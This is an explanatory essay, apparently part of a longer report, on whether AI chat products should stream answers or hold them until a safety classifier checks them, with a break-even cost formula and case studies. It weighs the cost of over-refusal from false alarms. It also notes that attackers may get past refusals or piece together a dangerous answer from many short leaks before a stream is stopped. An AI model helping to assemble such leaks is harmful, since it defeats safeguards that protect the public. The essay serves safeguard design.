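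Their system refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that these figures had limited its viability. Their replacement refused 0.05%. The company had ruled out losing streaming from the start, and it also found fewer than four extra refusals in a thousand hard to accept.

Anthropic now uses streaming classifiers in its developer interface. Its *Handle streaming refusals* explains that, for Claude 4 and later models, these classifiers can end an answer partway through with the stop reason "refusal", and it describes how to retry the request on another model. The company cites user experience as its reason for preserving streaming, but this is one company's judgment about its own products, and the user studies described earlier suggest that a one- or two-second wait does little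 harm.

### Holding by default

Holding text is an attractive default because it is easier to correct if it turns out to be the wrong choice. The developer can measure how often the checker flags text and relax the setting later. With streaming, the developer may first learn of a problem when a user reports it.

Holding text back until it is checked also protects users if the developer never wrote the code to retract it. In a service for children, or one that gives regulated advice, even briefly showing text that fails the check may be a failure that someone has to report and explain. With 50-token chunks, users wait 1.1 seconds to avoid this.

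### Streaming by default

Almost every answer passes the check, but holding text back delays all of them. Suppose a well-trained model produces flagged text once in a million answers. Holding each answer for 1.1 seconds would then make users wait a total of about 306 hours for each flagged answer blocked. *Real‑Time AI Streaming with Azure OpenAI and SignalR* (pranav_pratik, 2025), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, argues that users now expect instant feedback and that waiting for a full response breaks engagement.

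This argument relies on the model's own refusals. It is strong when the users are employees who summarize their own documents and have no reason to attack the system. It is weaker for a public chatbot, where some users will try to get past the refusals.

### Streaming with a fast classifier

For some harms, it hardly matters if a user sees a small part of a dangerous answer before it is stopped. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI system gives a non-expert significant help with a chemical or biological weapon only if it is reliable, answers the great majority of the necessary questions, and gives detailed and correct information. Fifty tokens of one answer don't meet these conditions. A classifier that stops the stream soon after the dangerous part begins can therefore prevent most of the harm while other users still get text immediately.

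The argument fails when a single sentence is enough to cause harm. A slur, a private phone number or encouragement to a suicidal user fits easily into 50 tokens. The argument also holds only if repeated attempts are limited, since an attacker may be able to assemble a full answer from many short leaks.

### The copyright commitment

Microsoft promises to defend Azure customers against certain claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. To qualify, customers must instruct the model to avoid infringement, test for copied material, keep the results and use particular filters, according to Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. One of these filters compares the output with an index of known text, such as song lyrics and news articles.

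If a customer uses the asynchronous filter and it flags text as protected after display, the commitment doesn't apply to that text. Microsoft's streaming guide says only that such text "might not be eligible", but the page of contract requirements clearly excludes it. The commitment still applies to flagged code if the customer complies with the license that the filter cites.

The exclusion is narrow, but it affects text that the filter has matched to a known work. If the filter misses a copied passage, the commitment can still apply in either mode. If the filter recognizes the passage, the default mode keeps it from the user, but the asynchronous mode may already have delivered it, leaving the customer without protection. Since July 2024, new deployments have had the protected-text filter on by default, so a developer may run into this exclusion without having chosen the filter.

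### Rules for products that children use

Regulators in England and Australia have written rules that affect the choice, but the rules focus on the result and don't specify when a check must run.

In *Generative AI* (2026), England's Department for Education updated its product standards for schools. Throughout a conversation, products should "effectively and reliably" prevent learners from generating or accessing harmful content. When a product blocks something, it should tell the learner why in language suited to their age. It should also alert a supervisor when a learner sees or tries to see harmful content.

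The filtering standards don't mention streaming. But a child who reads a passage before the app deletes it has accessed it, so showing text before checking it is hard to reconcile with reliably preventing access. *Real Time Content Filtering in a World of Generative AI*, from the British online safety charity SWGfL, described the 2025 version of the standards as non-statutory guidance that applies only to England.

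The UK's Online Safety Act also covers some services, including AI services that let users share content with one another or that search live websites. These services must use highly effective age checks to stop children from encountering pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A child would plausibly "encounter" text even if it appeared for only three seconds.

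Australia's legally enforceable rules require companion chatbots either to avoid generating sexually explicit and similar material or to use suitable age checks, according to eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Companies that breach a direction to comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. However, enforcement targets systemic failures rather than individual incidents, according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026). One late retraction is therefore unlikely to bring a penalty, but a product that regularly shows children explicit text before removing it could look like a systemic failure.

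### A rule for when holding pays

A developer can compare the harm that holding prevents with the waiting it causes. Holding is worthwhile when

p × h > c × d

Here p is the chance that a request produces flagged text that the user would otherwise see, h is the harm per case in dollars, c is the cost of one second's wait, and d is the delay in seconds. The left side is the average harm prevented per request, and the right side is the cost of waiting per request. The harm at which the two are equal is

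break-even h = c × d / p

Suppose the check flags 1 in 10,000 responses (p), each second of delay costs $0.001 (c), and the check delays each response by 0.5 seconds (d). Waiting then costs $0.0005 per response, or $5 per flagged response. If showing a flagged response does more than $5 of harm on average, the developer should hold responses until they are checked.

The table keeps c at $0.001 and varies the other two numbers. The 3.1-second delay is the average difference between streaming and not streaming in NVIDIA's test of 20 requests. All other numbers are invented or come from the running example.

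| Delay | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | $0.50 | $5 | $500 |
| 1.1 seconds (50-token chunks) | $1.10 | $11 | $1,100 |
| 3.1 seconds (NVIDIA's test) | $3.10 | $31 | $3,100 |
| 8.1 seconds (whole answer) | $8.10 | $81 | $8,100 |

Developers can easily overestimate p by counting harmful text that the checker misses, which the user sees in either mode. If 1 answer in 8,000 is harmful and the checker catches 80% of those, p is 1 in 10,000. It also excludes flagged text that the app removes before the user reaches it.

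The harm h is likewise only the *extra* harm from showing the text before checking it. If the stream stops 55 tokens into a dangerous answer, h is the harm done by those 55 tokens, not by the full answer.

The cost of waiting depends on whether the developer counts the user's loss or the provider's. A cost of $0.001 a second values the user's time at $3.60 an hour. That is low, but people can think or look elsewhere during a short wait. The provider's loss may be smaller still. Judging by the WildChat figures, seven extra seconds of blank screen would lose the provider two or three follow-up messages per hundred replies, or about 0.36 for each second. Those lost messages alone would amount to $0.001 a second only if each were worth about $0.28.

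Developers can use the same method to decide whether to hold the whole answer instead of chunks. Holding the whole answer adds 7 seconds of waiting, which costs $0.007 per answer. If a check of the whole answer would stop harm that chunked release would miss in only 1 answer in 100,000, holding everything is worthwhile only if each such case does more than $700 of harm.

The rule also covers copyright claims. Suppose 1 flagged song lyric in 1,000 leads to a claim that costs the company $50,000. Then h is $50, well above the $5 break-even, so the company should hold the text. If the tool is internal and the chance of a claim is 1 in 100,000, h falls to $0.50 and streaming is better.

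### Adding false alarms

The rule so far assumes that the same checker runs in both modes. It then raises about the same number of false alarms whether the text is held or streamed, so false alarms make little difference to the choice between the modes. Holding may even make them less disruptive, because the server can generate another answer before the user has seen anything.

False alarms matter much more when the alternative is to have no checker. If f is the chance of wrongly blocking an answer and w is the cost of each mistake, holding with a checker is worthwhile when

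p × h > c × d + f × w

With the earlier numbers and a cost of $0.10 per wrongly blocked answer, the break-even harm rises from $5 to

- $6 if the checker wrongly blocks 0.1% of answers,
- $15 if it blocks 1%,
- $79 if it blocks 7.4%, which was SentGuard's average rate on its test sets.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, wrong refusals harm users as much as the half-second delay does. Above that rate, developers gain more by making the checker more accurate than by making it faster. Anthropic reduced refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests. If nearly all of those refusals were mistakes, the reduction would be worth about $0.00033 per request, the same as shortening the wait by a third of a second.

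### Rare and very severe harms

For a harm such as help with a biological weapon, p is tiny and h is enormous, and nobody knows either number well. Suppose p is between 1 in a trillion and 1 in a billion, and h is between $10 million and $10 billion. Their product then ranges from $0.00001 to $10 per request, or from a fiftieth of the cost of a half-second wait to 20,000 times that cost, so a developer could justify either holding the text back or streaming it by picking convenient estimates.

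Reviewing more answers won't settle whether to stream or delay. If reviewers read N randomly chosen answers and find no harmful case, the true rate, p, could still be as high as about 3 / N, with 95% confidence. If each case does $10 million of harm, streaming beats a half-second delay only if p is below 1 in 20 billion. To establish that, reviewers would have to read about 60 billion answers without finding a case.

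The rate p can also rise suddenly, because an attacker who discovers a weakness will use it again and may publish it. And the rule adds up the convenience of millions of users and weighs it against a disaster that could fall on people who never used the product. Many people would reject that comparison even if the numbers were known.

For such harms, it makes more sense to start by setting a limit on how much dangerous text an attacker could receive, across repeated attempts, without getting real help. The developer then looks for the fastest system that stays within that limit. The developer can still weigh the delay to users when choosing between systems that meet the limit, but a shorter delay can't justify exceeding it.

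### A children's tutor

A tutor for schoolchildren should hold each answer until it is checked, because the delay is short. Under the English standards, a tutor should begin with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt, so its answers should be short. At 50 tokens a second, a 60-token hint takes 1.2 seconds to write and 0.1 seconds to check, so the server can release the whole answer after 1.3 seconds.

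If 1 request in 20,000 produces flagged text, the break-even harm is $26. An hour of staff time with an upset child and their parents would probably cost more than that, before counting the harm to the child. For a 400-token explanation, the wait would be 8.1 seconds and the break-even harm would be $162. The developer could release explanations this long in chunks, or have the tutor teach in smaller steps, which the standards favor anyway.

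False alarms need particular attention here, because a checker that blocks lessons on genocide or human reproduction would make the tutor useless for parts of the curriculum. The standards call for filtering in any case, so the remedy is tuning the checker to the pupils' age and subject rather than showing pupils unchecked text.

### An internal coding assistant

At $90 an hour, a programmer's time costs $0.025 a second. If 1 request in 10,000 produces flagged text, a 1.1-second wait on every request costs $275 per flagged output. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if showing that output would do more than $275 of harm, and showing an employee a few lines of bad code rarely does close to that much.

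For a programmer who only wants the finished code, the only delay that matters is the final 0.1-second check, so the break-even is $25. That is still more than the likely harm from merely displaying the code, so the assistant should stream.

The right time to check code is when the assistant saves or commits it, as AWS recommends. On Azure, this is also the time to handle any code that the filter has matched to a public repository. The company can follow the cited license and keep Microsoft's copyright protection, or discard the code. An assistant that runs commands by itself needs a check before each consequential action.

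### A general chatbot with a biology safeguard

A public chatbot answers millions of harmless questions and a few that could contribute to a catastrophe. Holding every answer in full would be expensive. If each second of waiting costs a user $0.001, waiting for a million answers costs users $8,100 when the server holds each one whole, and $1,100 when it releases them in 50-token chunks.

Selective delay costs much less. At the rates that Cunningham and colleagues measured, a million answers would include 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. If each second check paused the answer for 2 seconds, the pauses would cost $110. Even if every refusal were a mistake that cost $0.10, the total would be $160.

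At that price, the safeguard would be worth its cost if it prevented one $10 million harm in about 62 billion answers. The estimate of the harm is as uncertain as before, but it matters much less now that the cost is so low. The developer still has to keep the leak within the limit by measuring how many tokens reach the user before the pause and watching for accounts that trigger the pause repeatedly.

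If a user mentions suicide, one wrong sentence could do lasting harm, and a fast classifier might catch it only after the user has read it. A chatbot can hold back each answer in those conversations until the whole answer is checked, and keep streaming in others.
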